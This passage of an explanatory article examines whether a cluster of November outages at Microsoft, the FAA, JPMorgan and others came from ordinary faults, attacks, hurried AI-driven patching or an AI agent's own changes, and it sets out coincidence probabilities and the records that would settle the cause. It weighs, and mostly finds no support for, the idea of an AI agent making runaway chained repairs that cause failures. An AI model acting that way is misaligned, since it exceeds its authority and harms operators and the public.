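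Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, makes a stronger objection in the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'*. He asks how companies can know an outage wasn't a cyberattack if they don't know what caused it. That goes a little too far, because an organisation with a complete set of access logs could rule out an attack before finding the cause. The public hasn't seen those logs.

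A change log would support the claim from Mullin's contact if it showed an AI agent's account making a rapid series of repairs just before the failure, each responding to the effects of the last. The two best-documented failures do not fit this pattern. Microsoft's defect had been in place since July, and the FAA's trouble started with a person at a remote site. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA's new AI tool, SMART, played no role. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) says Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools. JPMorgan's and Apple's brief explanations are equally compatible with an AI agent or a human engineer having made the change.

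### Patching faster than systems can take

Senator Mark Warner, the incoming chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a less direct role for AI. Organisations now use AI to search their software for security flaws, and it finds far more than people did. To fix the flaws before attackers can use them, organisations often rush to install many patches at once with too little testing, and some patches break something. In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, he compares the situation to a building that used to have one leaking pipe a month and now has a hundred in a day.

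Operators have reason to install patches quickly. Google warned in the same week that attackers were using AI to study software updates, work out which flaw each one repairs, and build attacks on anyone who hasn't installed it. An operator who spends two extra weeks testing a patch is therefore exposed for that time to a flaw the patch has revealed.

Patching pressure could cause many more outages even if no single update looked unusual. Suppose the hypothetical hospital installs 10 updates a month, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of causing an outage. It would then average one outage every 20 months. If AI-discovered flaws raised the number of updates to 100 a month, the average would rise to one outage every two months. If hurried testing also doubled the risk per update, it would rise to one a month. Each outage would look like an ordinary bad update in the hospital's records, unless those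 records showed who or what had found the flaw.

Warner's explanation fits some of the November failures better than others:

| Failure | Could a rushed security patch have caused it? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Unlikely, because the defect had been running for over three months |
| FAA | No, on the published accounts, because the contractor was replacing physical equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | Possibly, if that morning's software release was a security patch |
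| United Airlines | Too little is known |
| Apple | Possibly, if the internal update was a security patch |
| NSA | Possibly, if the scheduled maintenance included security patches |

Warner himself says the FAA's outage had nothing to do with patching. His explanation could fit only three cases, JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA. He had spoken to experts at all three, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026), so he may know something that isn't public. But he called his assessment preliminary, and his statement gave no technical findings, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*. He was also using the outages to promote an AI safety bill.

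Administration officials disagreed. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, named a patch for the web programming language PHP as the catalyst, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that any of the incidents were related (Townhall's *Fox News' Laura Ingraham Couldn't Believe We Have No Cybersecurity Czar* (2026)). Clayton also told a House committee that his gut feeling was that the timing was a coincidence. Neither of the two failures with detailed public accounts, Microsoft's defect and the FAA's router problem, came from a PHP patch.

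A proper test of Warner's idea would compare the number of urgent patches, and the number of outages per patch, at many organisations before and after they started using AI to look for flaws. A rise in urgent patches with no rise in outages would count against him, however many weeks had bad outages.

### Why coincidence is hard to judge

T.J. Marlin, who runs the firm Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many systems was "statistically improbable". To know that, he would need to know how often such outages normally happen. Suppose outages large enough to make national news occur independently and at a steady average rate:

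| Average number per week | Chance of six or more in a given week | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 58% |

If there is normally one such outage a week, even one week with six in a whole year would be surprising. If there are normally two, a year without such a week would be slightly unusual. So Marlin could be right or badly wrong, depending on the normal rate, which nobody arguing about the outages gave.

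The last column is the relevant one because nobody chose this week in advance. People noticed it because it was bad, and they would have asked the same questions about a bad week in March. The figures in that column are still too low for a fair comparison, since they cover only calendar weeks and the November failures ran from a Thursday to the following Tuesday. Searching every six-day stretch in the year would find more clusters.

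The count of six is also uncertain. On 16 November Mike Chapple, a professor at Notre Dame, counted three serious incidents (The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports 'software bug' is disrupting transactions*). Two days later a congressman counted five, and other lists included the hotel company Marriott or the payroll software firm Workday. Even a 40-minute problem at the National Weather Service made the news (UA.News, 2026). Rumours of a global cyberattack planned for 17 November were already spreading, so people were looking for failures and connecting them.

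Similar faults have happened before. In January 2023, a failed alert system for pilots halted departures nationwide. People feared a cyberattack then too, but the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files (Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026)). Fox Business' *Customers at major US banks hit with deposit delays* describes a processing fault that affected five large banks at once. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that two Dallas airports stopped flights for about five hours after a telecommunications failure, and that L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked. These cases show that such failures can be explained without advanced AI, but they don't establish how often several would be expected in the same week.

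Outages also aren't fully independent, because organisations share suppliers and often install the same updates, so some clustering is normal even without a hidden actor. Coincidence seems the best explanation for the Microsoft and FAA failures, since a single cause would have to explain both a July software fix and a faulty cable in Arkansas. Pressure to patch software might link some of the other four outages.

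### What it would take to name the cause

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fault | A change with a known human author, and a test that reproduces the failure | Changes or accounts that nobody can explain | Microsoft's incident report, testimony about the FAA, short statements from the others |
| An attack | Outside logins, stolen credentials or malicious code | Complete logs that match every account to its rightful user | Denials, but not the logs |
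| An AI agent's own action | An agent's account that wrote, approved or ran the change | A person who made the change and can explain it | Denials from Microsoft, and from Duffy about one tool |
| AI-driven patching | A work order linking the update to a flaw that AI found, and shortened testing | An update unrelated to security, or one tested as usual | Warner's account of private conversations |

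The parties to the FAA outage disagreed about its cause, even though the site, device and technician were known. Bedford said the cause was a bad installation on a faulty line. Duffy blamed L3Harris's configuration of the router and said the router itself was sound. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said it had asked the manufacturer to change the software. The manufacturer's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said it had received no such request (Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026)).

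They also disagreed about access to the evidence. Duffy told senators on 2 December, "I can't get the logs because they own it", and Bedford said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician (The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*). L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been reading the logs at its headquarters since 14 November, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. Also on 2 December, Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate (MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*). By early December, that inquiry had produced no findings, and the FAA's own analysis was still preliminary.

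People noticed this outage within minutes, but nearly three weeks later the cause was still in dispute. If an AI system had caused it, the relevant detection lag would be the time until someone recognised the AI's role, which could be far longer than the outage.

Even complete logs might not settle whether AI caused an outage. An agent may act through an engineer's account, and an engineer may submit AI-written code under their own name, so a log that lists only people doesn't rule out AI. Evidence that an AI wrote the code also doesn't prove that AI was the cause. If an AI had written Microsoft's July fix, the company's tests would still have missed the defect and the Teams traffic would still have moved. Investigators would have to ask, as with the AWS outage of December 2025, whether a person would have made the same mistake.

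Operators can make the question much easier to answer if they record what wrote each change, who approved it, which account ran it and how the underlying flaw was found. They have to record this when they make the change, because an engineer may not remember in November which lines of a July fix came from an AI. The hospital would also need a contract that gives it its suppliers' logs after a failure. Duffy admitted that he hadn't seen the exact wording of the L3Harris contract on this point (Attack of the Fanboy's *What caused the Nov. 13 FAA nationwide ground stop?*), and it is better to know such terms before an investigation starts.
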